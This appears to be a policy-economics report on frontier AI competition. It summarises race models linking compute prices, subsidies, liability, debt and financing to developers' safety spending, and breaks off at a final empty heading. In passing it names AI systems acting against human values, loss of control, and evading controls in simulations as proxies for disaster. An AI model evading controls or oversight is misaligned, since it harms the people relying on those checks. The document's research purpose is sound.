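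Well-funded newcomers have had mixed results. Anthropic, xAI and Inflection AI all had enough money to train large models, but only Anthropic, which released Claude months after ChatGPT, won enough customers to outsell OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, soon had more computing capacity than its Grok models needed. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and less than a year later Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff.

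### Four kinds of lead

No company was ahead in everything in 2026.

| Kind of lead | Who was ahead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Disputed | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score on Epoch AI's index in September; thezvi preferred Claude Opus 5.5 in October |
| Revenue | Anthropic | Run rate of $71 billion in September, against $50 billion for OpenAI in October |
| Consumer distribution | OpenAI | ChatGPT had 50 percent of web visits to leading AI platforms in March, Google's Gemini 22 percent and Claude 10 percent |
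| Capacity | Amazon, Google and Microsoft | They own data centres that developers rent |

Anthropic's lead in revenue is smaller than it looks. If Anthropic subtracted its partners' fees from revenue, as OpenAI does, its run rate would be roughly $59 billion.

The lead is also easy to lose, because many customers can leave at short notice. Anthropic has begun offering lower prices to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years. According to Kahn, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future sales by June 2026, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter pace.

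OpenAI's position with consumers has weakened too. ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from 66 percent in July 2025 to 50 percent eight months later, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by Parameter. Those figures leave out much of businesses' AI use, which explains how Claude could have a tenth of the visits and more revenue than OpenAI.

A lead in computing capacity probably lasts longest, because rivals need years to build data centres and secure power for them. Google is especially well placed because it has its own chips, data centres and models. When a customer on Google's cloud chooses Claude over Gemini, Google still collects a fee, and it also rents chips to Anthropic and owns part of the company.

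## A model of compute prices and safety spending

Cheaper compute lets a developer do more safety work, but it also lets the developer and its rivals race harder. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses an economic model to study when each effect outweighs the other. In the model, developers compete to build a powerful AI system that could cause a disaster, for example by acting against human values. Earlier models of such races took each developer's capabilities as given. In this one, developers buy compute, so the model can show how a price change or a subsidy alters what they do with it.

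### How the model works

Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit. It uses an amount X<sub>p</sub> to improve performance, p, and an amount X<sub>s</sub> to improve safety, s:

p = BX<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

s = AX<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup>p<sup>−θ</sup>

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α (alpha) and β (beta) set how quickly results grow with compute. If β is 0.5, for example, four times the compute doubles performance. The exponent θ (theta) measures the trade-off between safety and performance. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s unless the developer does more safety work. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety, and if θ is negative, better systems are easier to make safe.

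A developer's safety, s, is the odds that it causes no disaster. The probability that it causes no disaster is s/(1 + s), so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or 80 percent. Its chance of winning the race, q, is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. If one developer's performance is 3 and its only rival's is 1, its chance of winning is 75 percent.

The winner receives a prize worth 1, but only if there is no disaster. After a disaster nobody gets the prize, and each developer bears a cost d. A developer's expected payoff is

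u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X<sub>s</sub> + X<sub>p</sub>)

where σ (sigma) is the chance that no disaster happens. This formula applies when risks are independent, meaning that any developer can cause a disaster whether or not it wins. To find σ, one multiplies the developers' chances of causing none. Jensen and colleagues also study a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster. Each developer's chance of causing none then counts in proportion to its chance of winning.

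The choice between these rules can greatly change the calculated chance of disaster. Suppose a careful developer has a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster and an 80 percent chance of winning, while its careless rival has a 50 percent chance of causing no disaster and a 20 percent chance of winning. If either developer can cause a disaster and the risks are independent, the chance of no disaster is 45 percent (0.9 × 0.5). If only the winner can cause one, the chance is 82 percent (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5).

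All developers choose their spending at the same time. Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could gain by changing only its own.

### When cheaper compute raises the risk

Suppose a developer multiplies both uses of compute by c. The extra safety work multiplies s by c<sup>α</sup>. Performance grows by a factor of c<sup>β</sup>, which multiplies s by c<sup>−θβ</sup>. Together, the two effects multiply s by c<sup>α − θβ</sup>.

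The table shows what happens when two identical developers with independent risks each use four times as much compute for both purposes. It assumes α = β = 0.5 and s = 4 at the start, when the chance of no disaster is 64 percent.

| θ | s after the increase | One developer causes no disaster | Neither developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 89 percent | 79 percent |
| 1 | 4 | 80 percent | 64 percent |
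| 2 | 2 | 67 percent | 44 percent |

These figures scale the inputs without solving for the new equilibrium. When compute becomes cheaper, developers may also change how they divide it. For two identical developers with independent risks, the equilibrium conditions are

rX<sub>s</sub> = ασ(½ + d)/(1 + s)

rX<sub>p</sub> = βσ[¼ − θ(½ + d)/(1 + s)]

The left sides are how much each developer spends on safety and on performance. The right sides contain s but not the price. If s stayed the same, a price cut would therefore leave both budgets unchanged, and each would buy proportionally more compute. By the scaling rule, s does stay the same if θ = α/β, so the price of compute then has no effect on safety.

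The next table shows the solutions to these conditions for the same two developers, assuming that they lose only the prize in a disaster (d = 0). A and B are set so that s = 4 at the original price.

| Price of compute | No disaster, θ = 0 | No disaster, θ = 1 | No disaster, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the original | 76 percent | 64 percent | 61 percent |
| Original | 64 percent | 64 percent | 64 percent |
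| Four times the original | 47 percent | 64 percent | 68 percent |

In this example, cheaper compute still makes disaster more likely at θ = 2, but the chance of avoiding one falls by only 3 percentage points, not the 20 that the simple scaling calculation predicts. Developers respond to the greater danger by using 4.2 times as much compute for safety and only 2.3 times as much for performance.

The first of the paper's four claims is that, when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. The paper's introduction states the condition in reverse, but the algebra supports the formal claim. A government that taxed compute to reduce risk would therefore need to know θ, α and β, because if θ were below α/β, the tax would make a safe outcome less likely.

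### Choosing whom to subsidise

A government or cloud company can also lower the price of compute for one developer. Cloud companies already do this by giving partners discounts, and a chip maker's warrants can have the same effect.

The second claim is that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, provided that developers would lose something beyond the prize in a disaster. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk because it lets the recipient compete harder, and when θ is high, the extra performance makes its system more dangerous.

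A very large subsidy has a different effect because it nearly decides the contest. A 1 percent gain in performance raises a developer's chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points when it is level with its rival, but by only about 0.05 points when it already has a 95 percent chance. The leader then gains more from safety work, which protects the prize, than from raising its chance of winning further, and its cheap compute lets it do a lot of that work.

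Jensen and colleagues do not mention that the claim fails when risks are independent and θ is zero. In that case, the unsubsidised developer still pays the full price and can afford only limited safety. If its chance of causing no disaster is 80 percent, the overall chance of no disaster cannot exceed 80 percent, however safe the subsidised developer becomes. When θ is above zero, this limit disappears because a developer that falls far behind builds a weaker and therefore safer system.

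The third claim is about which developer to subsidize when one is better at turning compute into performance and the subsidy is moderate. In the paper's example, the better developer is twice as productive, and the subsidy halves the recipient's compute price. If the risks are independent, subsidizing the less productive developer does more for safety when θ is low, and subsidizing the more productive one does more when θ is high. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

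At low θ, both developers are willing to spend on safety. Subsidizing the leader widens the gap, and the laggard then cuts its safety spending because it has little chance of winning and so less to lose from a disaster. At high θ, a close race is the greater danger, and a wider gap relieves the pressure on the leader. But when θ is very high, giving no subsidy is safest in the paper's example. Helping smaller developers catch up could therefore raise the risk when θ is high, which is the case that worries safety advocates most.

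The fourth claim matters to investors who back a developer for its caution, but it depends on what caution means. Jensen and colleagues first define a cautious developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve, that is, that A is low. Suppose the true value of A is 10 and an overconfident rival believes it is 40. If the rival's s is actually 4, the rival believes it is 16, and so estimates its chance of not causing a disaster at 94 percent when the true chance is 80 percent.

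When only the winner can cause a disaster, supporting the cautious developer is safer than supporting its overconfident rival if their beliefs differ enough. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, supporting the overconfident developer can be safer. When the risks are independent, even a very large difference in beliefs does not guarantee that the cautious developer is the better choice.

Jensen and colleagues also try defining the cautious developer as the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. Under this definition, subsidizing the cautious developer is often worse than subsidizing its rival. The rival responds to the cautious developer's advantage by cutting corners, and the cautious developer's own safety spending may not make up for this. If the rival receives the subsidy instead, it is under less pressure to cut corners, and the cautious developer gives up little safety to keep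 pace.

The comparison assumes that even the cautious developer wants to win and values safety only because a disaster would make it forfeit the prize and suffer other losses. A developer that cared about safety for its own sake could use the subsidy quite differently.

### A fixed prize and a fixed number of developers

Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computer instead of proving them mathematically. They solved the model at many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held at all of them. They call the results "robust observations", which is fair, although the exception to the second claim shows that such checks can miss a case. The first claim is better supported because, for identical developers, the threshold follows from the equilibrium conditions.

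In the model, the size of the prize is fixed, so better performance affects who wins but not how much the winner gets. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their second claim may fail without this assumption. If a leader with no serious rival still earned more from a better system, it would have a reason to keep putting compute into performance.

If an outside change multiplies the prize by ten, it affects developers' choices in the same way as dividing both the price of compute and the cost of a disaster by ten. Investors' expectations can therefore matter as much as chip prices. Anthropic's valuation more than tripled between February and November 2026, while spot rents for Nvidia's B200 chips roughly doubled over a similar period. If the valuation is a fair measure of the prize, the price of compute fell by about 40 percent relative to the prize, even though it rose in dollars.

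The model also fixes the number of developers, although higher compute prices could drive some of them out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows how much this could matter. It models companies that choose how much of their compute to put into capability research during a period of rapid AI progress. Each company gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger it adds.

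| Competing companies | Share of compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 11 percent | 53 percent |
| Three | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| Four | 95 percent | 81 percent |

Gan took the row for three companies from a published scenario and used it to set the strength of competition, so that row is an assumption. The other rows follow from the model. They are not forecasts, but they suggest that more expensive compute could reduce risk by removing a competitor, even at a value of θ where Jensen and colleagues would expect it to do harm.

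Gan also finds that companies undo part of any safety improvement. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But companies respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Requiring every company to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute lowers the chance to 54 percent, while companies raise their research share to 75 percent.

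A rule that set one research share for all three companies would lower the chance of catastrophe far more. Their joint profit is highest at a share of only 0.06 percent, which would reduce the chance from 75 percent to 6 percent. If just one company adopted that share, the others would slow down only a little, and the chance would be 57 percent. The results depend heavily on the assumed starting chance. When Gan starts from 25 percent, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 points in the main case.

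### Races with more than one round

Real developers release one model after another and can respond to what their rivals do. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models a race with many rounds. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions or skips them to move faster. In the model, developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

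If skipping precautions makes a developer v times as fast, developers as a group do better by taking precautions when the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/v. But safe behaviour spreads only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3v). With v = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When the risk is between these thresholds, developers end up skipping precautions, although all would be better off if everyone took them.

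Han and colleagues then let safe developers punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, or reward other safe ones by speeding them up, though doing either also slows the developer that does it. Punishment usually works better when the risk lies between the two thresholds. But if the risk is below 33 percent, strong punishment can suppress fast development that would have been worth the risk. Rewards avoid this problem, but they help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the recipient gains 1 unit of speed and the giver loses 0.5, developers that give rewards can compete with unsafe ones when the risk is above 67 percent, rather than 78 percent.

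A compute subsidy resembles such a reward only if the recipient has to behave safely to get it. Jensen and colleagues study subsidies without this condition, and its absence may explain why the subsidies backfire so often. They suggest that later work examine discounts for developers that commit to a given level of safety.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, each holds back because a disaster would end its own profits too. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, and whether the firms race can depend on what each expects the other to do.

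Suppose both firms' profits would grow 10 percent a year if they raced and 5 percent if they moved only as fast as safety research allowed. If racing adds a constant risk of disaster, the two paths are equally profitable when that risk is 5 percent a year. Now suppose cheaper compute doubles the firms' top speed but doesn't help safety research. Racing then brings 20 percent growth and the slower path still brings 5 percent, so holding back is more profitable only if the risk exceeds 15 percent a year. This agrees with Jensen and colleagues' result that cheaper compute is dangerous when performance improves faster than safety.

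In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. This supports the idea that a subsidy to one developer can make its rival less careful. However, the experiment was a simplified game that left out the restraints a company's board, staff and regulators may impose.

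### What developers know about each other

Jensen and colleagues assume that developers know one another's costs, abilities and beliefs. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that such knowledge can be dangerous. In their model, each team has a random capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its system causes no disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is 0 if a team does not care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

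The table applies the paper's formulas to capabilities from 0 to 2, so a team's luck with capability can matter up to twice as much as giving up all its precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 33 percent | 50 percent | 53 percent |
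| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |

Knowing each other's capabilities gives a weak team reason to gamble and a leader with a close rival reason to drop its precautions. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 20 percent and a lead of 0.8 gives 80 percent. The case for a very large subsidy to one developer rests on similar reasoning, because a larger lead would raise the leader's safety level. Money that helps a laggard catch up would shrink the lead and lower that level.

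Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about information from Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to break an informal truce. The conclusions differ mainly because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and can use information only to decide how much risk to take, whereas firms that meet repeatedly can also use it to see whether a rival is still holding back. Frontier developers compete over many releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation, although a developer that believed the next AI model would decide the race might behave more like one of Armstrong and colleagues' teams.

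In Gan's model, sharing research findings reduces racing more than revealing capabilities does. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Delayed or partial publication would bring back some of the racing.

### When customers pay for safety

In all these races, developers lose something by being careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies harms that a developer's customers will pay to avoid. In its setup, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses. A travel agency, for example, might use the model in a chatbot that sometimes gives travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency bears the cost of such mistakes, so it will pay more for a safer model or do extra safety training itself.

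The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each business over its fee. The businesses add their own training, then compete for customers. Additional training reduces accidents, but each further improvement costs more than the last.

In this model, cheaper training never reduces safety. If doubling the safety data halves the accidents and the businesses do some of the training themselves, halving the cost of their data and training leads to 41 percent more safety data and 29 percent fewer accidents. Cheaper computing for serving customers also improves safety, because the businesses sell more and gain more from avoiding accidents. The result contrasts with Jensen and colleagues' first claim because Tsoy assumes that safety training does not make a model less useful and that a more capable model cannot cause a disaster that destroys everyone's profits.

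Even so, the provider may collect too little safety data, because it pays for all of its training but keeps only part of the benefit, with the businesses bargaining for the rest. If it keeps half, charges a flat subscription, and must collect four times as much data to double the effect on its customers' products, it collects about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the whole industry's profit. As long as the businesses also train the model, they make up the shortfall at greater expense and safety does not suffer, but the shortfall remains if they rely entirely on the provider.

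Competition generally pushes the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants fewer accidents than its rivals. Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum for safety would never reduce safety, but a strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's analysis covers everyday failures but not catastrophic risks. This matters for frontier developers because their customers have good reason to pay for a chatbot that gives accurate advice, but much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people. A developer could therefore meet its customers' demands and still neglect the risks in Jensen and colleagues' model. Its shareholders wouldn't bear the full losses from a disaster either, since limited liability caps their losses at what they invested.

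### How large theta might be

Jensen and colleagues vary θ but do not estimate it. Their evidence is mainly about how safety grows with compute. They cite Askell and colleagues (2021) and Bai and colleagues (2022), who found that language models' results on some safety benchmarks improved with compute in roughly the way Jensen and colleagues assume. Bai and colleagues also found that training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness scaled similarly with model size.

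If larger models are also easier to make harmless, θ may be low for that kind of safety, and cheaper compute may help. But the evidence only weakly supports this conclusion. Model size is not the same as compute, and a benchmark of harmful answers does not measure the odds of a disaster. The tests are also several years old, and a more capable system may fail in ways they could not detect.

Theta probably differs from one harm to another. Jensen and colleagues point out that few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but was unsafe, so the market may reward performance and safety together. But a car that can drive itself in cities as well as on motorways is both more useful and harder to keep safe. For AI systems, better performance could reduce simple mistakes (a low or negative θ) while making deliberate misuse or loss of control more dangerous (a high θ). Using a single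 θ for all these harms would then hide two opposite effects of cheaper compute.

The first claim depends only on whether θβ is greater than α, which researchers could test without measuring θ itself. They could give two versions of a system the same amount of safety training but train one with four times as much compute for performance. If that version's odds of behaving safely were half the other's, θβ would be 0.5. They could then quadruple the safety training while holding performance fixed. If the odds doubled, α would also be 0.5, and a change in the price of compute would have no effect on safety.

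Such a test would work for failures that are common enough to count. For a disaster that has never happened, researchers would have to measure a substitute, such as how often a system evades controls in a simulation, and assume that the odds of the real event change in the same way. They would also have to repeat the test as systems improved, because the model treats θ as constant and it may not be.

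## How funding can raise or lower a developer's willingness to take risks

Even a developer with no rivals may gain from taking a risk if others bear part of the loss. How it raises money affects how much of that loss its owners bear and how long they can wait.

### Harm larger than the company

A company that causes an accident can pay its victims no more than it owns, and limited liability protects its shareholders' other wealth. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens a company's reason to be careful. In its model, a company treats any liability larger than its assets as equal to its assets.

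Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can save $5 billion by skipping a safety test, but skipping it adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, ten times the saving. But the developer can lose only the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion, which is $4 billion less than it saves.

Shavell found that companies with more assets take more care. The developer in this example would run the test if the company were worth more than $500 billion. At Anthropic's IPO valuation of about $1.3 trillion, the company's expected loss from skipping the test would be $13 billion. It would still skip the test if the test cost $20 billion, even though the test prevents $50 billion of expected harm.

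A high valuation encourages caution only if the cost of the precaution is fairly fixed. If delaying a release to run a test costs 2 percent of the company's value, and skipping the test has an expected loss of only 1 percent, the developer skips it at any valuation. Share prices also change for reasons unrelated to danger. Anthropic's shares opened at $112 and had lost more than 20 percent of their value by the next day, according to Common Dreams' *'Not One Dollar'*.

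Whether a developer runs the test also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than due care. Suppose the test lowers the chance of an accident from 3 percent to 2 percent. Under strict liability, a developer runs the test only if the company is worth more than about $500 billion, because the test removes just one percentage point of risk. Under a negligence rule, if running the test counts as due care, it removes all of the developer's liability, so a developer worth about $167 billion would run it.

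*On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) shows that the comparison between strict liability and negligence depends on whether taking care requires effort, as Shavell assumes, or money. Under a negligence rule, courts must also decide what counts as due care, which is difficult for a new kind of AI system.

A cap on damages would weaken incentives most at the richest developers. With a $10 billion cap, the expected liability from skipping the test would fall to $0.1 billion for both developers, from $1 billion for the smaller one and $13 billion for the larger. The White House proposal to limit liability for cyber incidents, which Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer criticise, could have this effect if it covered AI developers.

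### Gambling with lenders' money

Risk shifting means taking a gamble whose gains go to the owners while part of the losses falls on creditors or the public. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) explains why debt encourages it. Suppose a company owes 100 and can choose between a safe plan that yields 90 and a gamble that yields 130 or 40 with equal probability.

| Plan | Total | Lenders receive | Owners receive |
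|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Gamble succeeds | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| Gamble fails | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Gamble, on average | 85 | 70 | 15 |

The gamble lowers the company's average value by 5, but the owners gain 15 because the lenders lose 20. If the company owed only 30, the owners would receive 60 from the safe plan and 55 on average from the gamble, so they would choose the safe plan. With these numbers, they prefer the gamble only when the debt exceeds 50.

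Jensen and Meckling point out that lenders can foresee this. Ignoring interest, lenders who expect the gamble will pay only 70 for the company's promise to repay 100, while lenders who trust it to follow the safe plan will pay 90. The owners therefore gain by committing to the safe plan in advance, and loan agreements often limit dividends and further borrowing. To protect themselves completely, lenders would have to control most of the company's operations. A lender can forbid new debt far more easily than it can judge how many weeks a developer should spend testing a model.

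Debt can also discourage useful precautions, an effect that Jensen and Meckling credit Myers with identifying. Suppose the owners could spend 5 of their own money on security work that raises the value of the safe plan from 90 to 98. The lenders would receive the whole gain of 8, so the owners would refuse to pay.

Neither effect is likely to be strong at a developer whose shares are worth far more than it owes. Anthropic's valuation stayed high after it disclosed its compute commitments, so its owners had much to lose from a failed gamble. They would have less to lose if its value collapsed while its compute payments stayed fixed.

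### Payment deadlines and cash reserves

Fixed payments can make a delay threaten a developer's survival. Suppose a developer has $30 billion in cash, earns $3 billion a month and must pay out $5 billion a month, so it will run out of money after 15 months. Its next model is due in 12 months and will add $4 billion a month to revenue. If tests at that point find a fault that takes six months to repair, the developer will go bankrupt three months before the repair is finished. If it had started with $60 billion, it could complete the repair and still have $24 billion left.

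Delaying the release to repair the model costs either developer $24 billion in revenue. If the unrepaired model has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident that destroys a company worth $600 billion, releasing it early carries an expected loss of $30 billion. The developer with more cash therefore gains by waiting. The developer with less cash would go bankrupt during the delay, so it releases the model early for a 95 percent chance of survival.

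The poorer developer needs only another $6 billion to finish the repair, so it might sell shares or borrow instead. But investors may be unable to tell whether the delay is for safety or because the model failed, and the developer may need the money when markets are falling.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower-than-expected growth could strain its cash and make default more likely, according to NDTV Profit. Default is unlikely in the short run because Anthropic's reserves would last for years even if revenue fell by a third. The company could therefore afford to hold back a model for several months. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it could do the same.

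A developer with more cash can afford to be more cautious, but its managers can also spend the money on larger training runs. A developer that doesn't need to raise money also has less need to satisfy lenders or investors who might ask about its precautions.

### The expectation of a rescue

A company that expects someone else to cover its losses has what the economist János Kornai called a soft budget constraint. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), he examined such constraints in Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, and saw some symptoms in mixed economies too. He argued that soft budget constraints make companies respond less to prices and can create excess demand.

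A developer could place a compute order that loses money on average if it expects somebody else to cover part of the cost of failure. Suppose it spends 100 on compute and has an even chance of earning 160 or nothing from it. The order loses 20 on average. If the developer expects somebody else to cover 60 percent of the cost of a failed order, it expects to gain 10 on average, so it places the order.

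*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) surveys later research that applied the idea to market economies. Governments and lenders often cannot commit in advance to refusing a rescue. If a developer's collapse would cost the economy $200 billion and a rescue would cost $80 billion, a government saves $120 billion by paying, even if it had promised not to.

A rescue that protects only lenders can still encourage owners to gamble. If a government guarantees the debt of 100 in the earlier example, the owners still gain 15 from the gamble, and the lenders no longer have a reason to object. The safe plan costs taxpayers 10, while the gamble costs them 30 on average. If the rescue also protects shareholders, the owners have less to lose from an accident.

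Some investors believe a large developer's failure would do enough damage to make a rescue tempting. Steve Eisman, the investor known from *The Big Short*, said in October 2026 that an OpenAI bankruptcy would put the US economy into recession immediately, according to Asianet Newsable's *Steve Eisman Warns OpenAI Is Now So Important*. He did not predict a bankruptcy or estimate the recession's size.

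Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports that two leading House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, drafted a resolution that month against using public money or exceptional regulatory support to rescue AI companies or their financiers. Even if the House adopted it, lawmakers could change their minds in a crisis.

Bond prices are better evidence of what lenders expect, because lenders lose money if they are wrong. Horowitz reports that yields on some of CoreWeave's bonds approached 18 percent in November 2026. Lenders who were confident of a rescue would have accepted much lower yields. They may be more confident that OpenAI would be rescued, since its failure would affect more companies.

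Suppliers may rescue a developer before any government does. If OpenAI needed $20 billion to avoid a default that would cost Nvidia $60 billion under its guarantees, Nvidia would be better off providing the money, even if it had no legal duty to.

### Start-ups funded in hot markets

Abundant money can also change which companies investors fund. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed 12,285 US start-ups from their first early-stage investment, received between 1985 and 2004, until the end of 2010. It compared start-ups first funded in busy quarters, or hot markets, with those first funded in quieter ones.

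| Outcome | Funded in busier quarters | Funded in quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 32 percent | 18 percent |
| Sold shares to the public | 10 percent | 13 percent |
| Average value at IPO, before new money | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding, if the company later had an IPO | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

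Successful start-ups were worth more if they were funded in busy quarters, which suggests that investors were not simply backing worse companies at those times. Multiplying the share of start-ups that had an IPO by the average value of those that did gives about $38 million per start-up in busy quarters and $26 million in quiet ones. These figures don't measure investors' profit, because they exclude acquisitions and the larger sums that investors put into each company in busy quarters.

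The differences remained when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared start-ups in the same industry and controlled for factors such as age and money raised. When they excluded companies first funded from 1998 to 2000, the height of the internet boom, the link between hot markets and failure was less than half as strong but still present. Individual investors also made riskier choices in hot markets than they did at other times. Experienced investors had larger successes in those markets, while less experienced investors had more failures without clearly larger successes.

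Good technical opportunities could both attract money and be risky, so Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked for changes in funding that had another cause. They used the money raised five to eight quarters earlier by buyout funds, which buy established companies rather than back start-ups. Pension funds and universities often invest in both buyout and venture funds, so the two tend to receive money together. The effects on failure and on value at IPO were larger with this method, which suggests that plentiful capital itself makes investors more willing to take risks. This conclusion assumes that buyout fundraising is linked to the riskiness of start-ups two years later only through the supply of venture capital.

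Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot markets investors fund everything they would have backed anyway, plus "new, more radical things". In AI, that could mean more developers with unusual methods, including new approaches to safety. The study measures commercial failure rather than accidents. It shows which companies investors choose, so it can't tell us whether an established developer becomes less careful when it receives more money.

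### Who can demand caution

An insurer can reward precautions with lower premiums if it can see them. If a policy covered $1 trillion of the harm in the earlier example, skipping the test would raise a fair premium by $10 billion and save only $5 billion, so the developer would run the test. But if the insurer could not tell whether the developer had run it, the premium would be the same either way, and the developer would have less reason to be careful than without insurance.

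A developer with few assets has little reason to buy such a policy. For the $100 billion developer, 98 percent of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers laws that require companies to have insurance or enough assets to pay for the harm they cause. Such laws can make companies more careful, but they may also keep out those with few assets. Requiring $500 billion of assets would make the test worthwhile for every developer that qualified, but it would exclude nearly all developers.

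Lenders care about an accident only to the extent that it threatens repayment. If lenders provided $40 billion of the developer's $100 billion, they would expect to lose $0.4 billion from skipping the test, and the owners would expect to lose $0.6 billion. Their combined expected loss of $1 billion would still be less than the $5 billion saved. Even a perfect agreement between owners and lenders would not account for the other $49 billion of expected harm.

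Customers also have an interest in a developer's survival. Jensen and Meckling gave the example of computer buyers, who depend on the manufacturer for maintenance and new software. If replacing a failed developer's model would cost a business $10 million, a 10 percent chance of failure costs it $1 million on average, and it may demand a discount of that size. The risk of having to offer such discounts gives a healthy developer a reason to protect its finances, but the discounts reduce the revenue of a developer that is already running out of cash.

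Securities law discourages developers from hiding problems, because investors can sue over misleading statements. Suppose concealing a fault saves $5 billion but has a 20 percent chance of leading to $40 billion in damages and penalties. The expected cost is $8 billion, so the developer gains by disclosing the fault. But the law requires disclosure, not safety, so a developer can warn investors about a risk and still take it. Anthropic's prospectus has more than 90 pages of risk factors and warns that the company's safeguards may be inadequate, NDTV Profit reports.

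Where the threat of losing money is too weak, Shavell suggests safety regulation or criminal penalties. A rule requiring the test would work whatever the developer's valuation, if regulators knew which tests mattered. Criminal penalties could deter managers who would lose little money from an accident.

### When financial risk makes a system more dangerous

Financial risk, the chance that investors or lenders lose money, is different from the risk that an AI system harms people. CoreWeave has about $50 billion of debt, according to Horowitz, and its lenders could lose billions without any AI model becoming more dangerous. A profitable developer with no debt could still release a dangerous model, because most of the harm would fall on others.

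Financial trouble increases the danger from a developer's models when the company drops a precaution to try to survive. A developer that has to cut $1 billion in spending could cut safety testing or cancel a large training run. Cutting the tests makes its next release more dangerous, while cancelling the run may leave it with a less capable and less dangerous model.

An accident can also strain a developer's finances, since customers may leave and lenders may refuse new loans just as lawsuits increase its costs. With less cash and less time, the developer may be tempted to release its next model before it is ready.

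### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | What one should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | Less valuable developers skip more of the expensive precautions; a cap on damages reduces care most at the richest | Developers take the same care after a cap |
| Risk shifting | Developers gamble more as their debts approach their value | Developers near insolvency become more cautious |
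| Payment deadlines | Developers shorten tests when cash is low and large payments are due | Testing time does not vary with cash |
| Expected rescue | Lenders charge little despite heavy losses, and developers keep ordering compute as prices rise | Borrowing costs rise steeply with losses |
| Hot markets | Investors back more unusual developers, which fail more often but are worth more when they succeed | Failures rise but successes are no larger |
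| Cash reserves | Developers with more cash delay longer when tests find a fault | Developers with plenty of cash release faulty models just as quickly |
| More value to lose | Developers buy more fixed-cost precautions as their valuations rise | Spending on precautions does not rise |
| Outside demands for caution | Developers improve the precautions that insurers, lenders, customers or investors can check | Precautions stay the same after checks begin |

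Either risk shifting or a payment deadline could explain why a developer short of cash released a model early. A new loan could help distinguish the two explanations, because it postpones the deadline but gives the owners more reason to gamble. If testing became more thorough after the loan, the deadline was probably the stronger influence. Selling new shares would not help distinguish them, because it weakens both pressures.

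Developers often raise money when their models are becoming more capable. More testing after a funding round may therefore be a response to a more dangerous model rather than to the funding. A fair comparison would be between developers with similar models but different finances.

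## Conditions and control rights attached to the money

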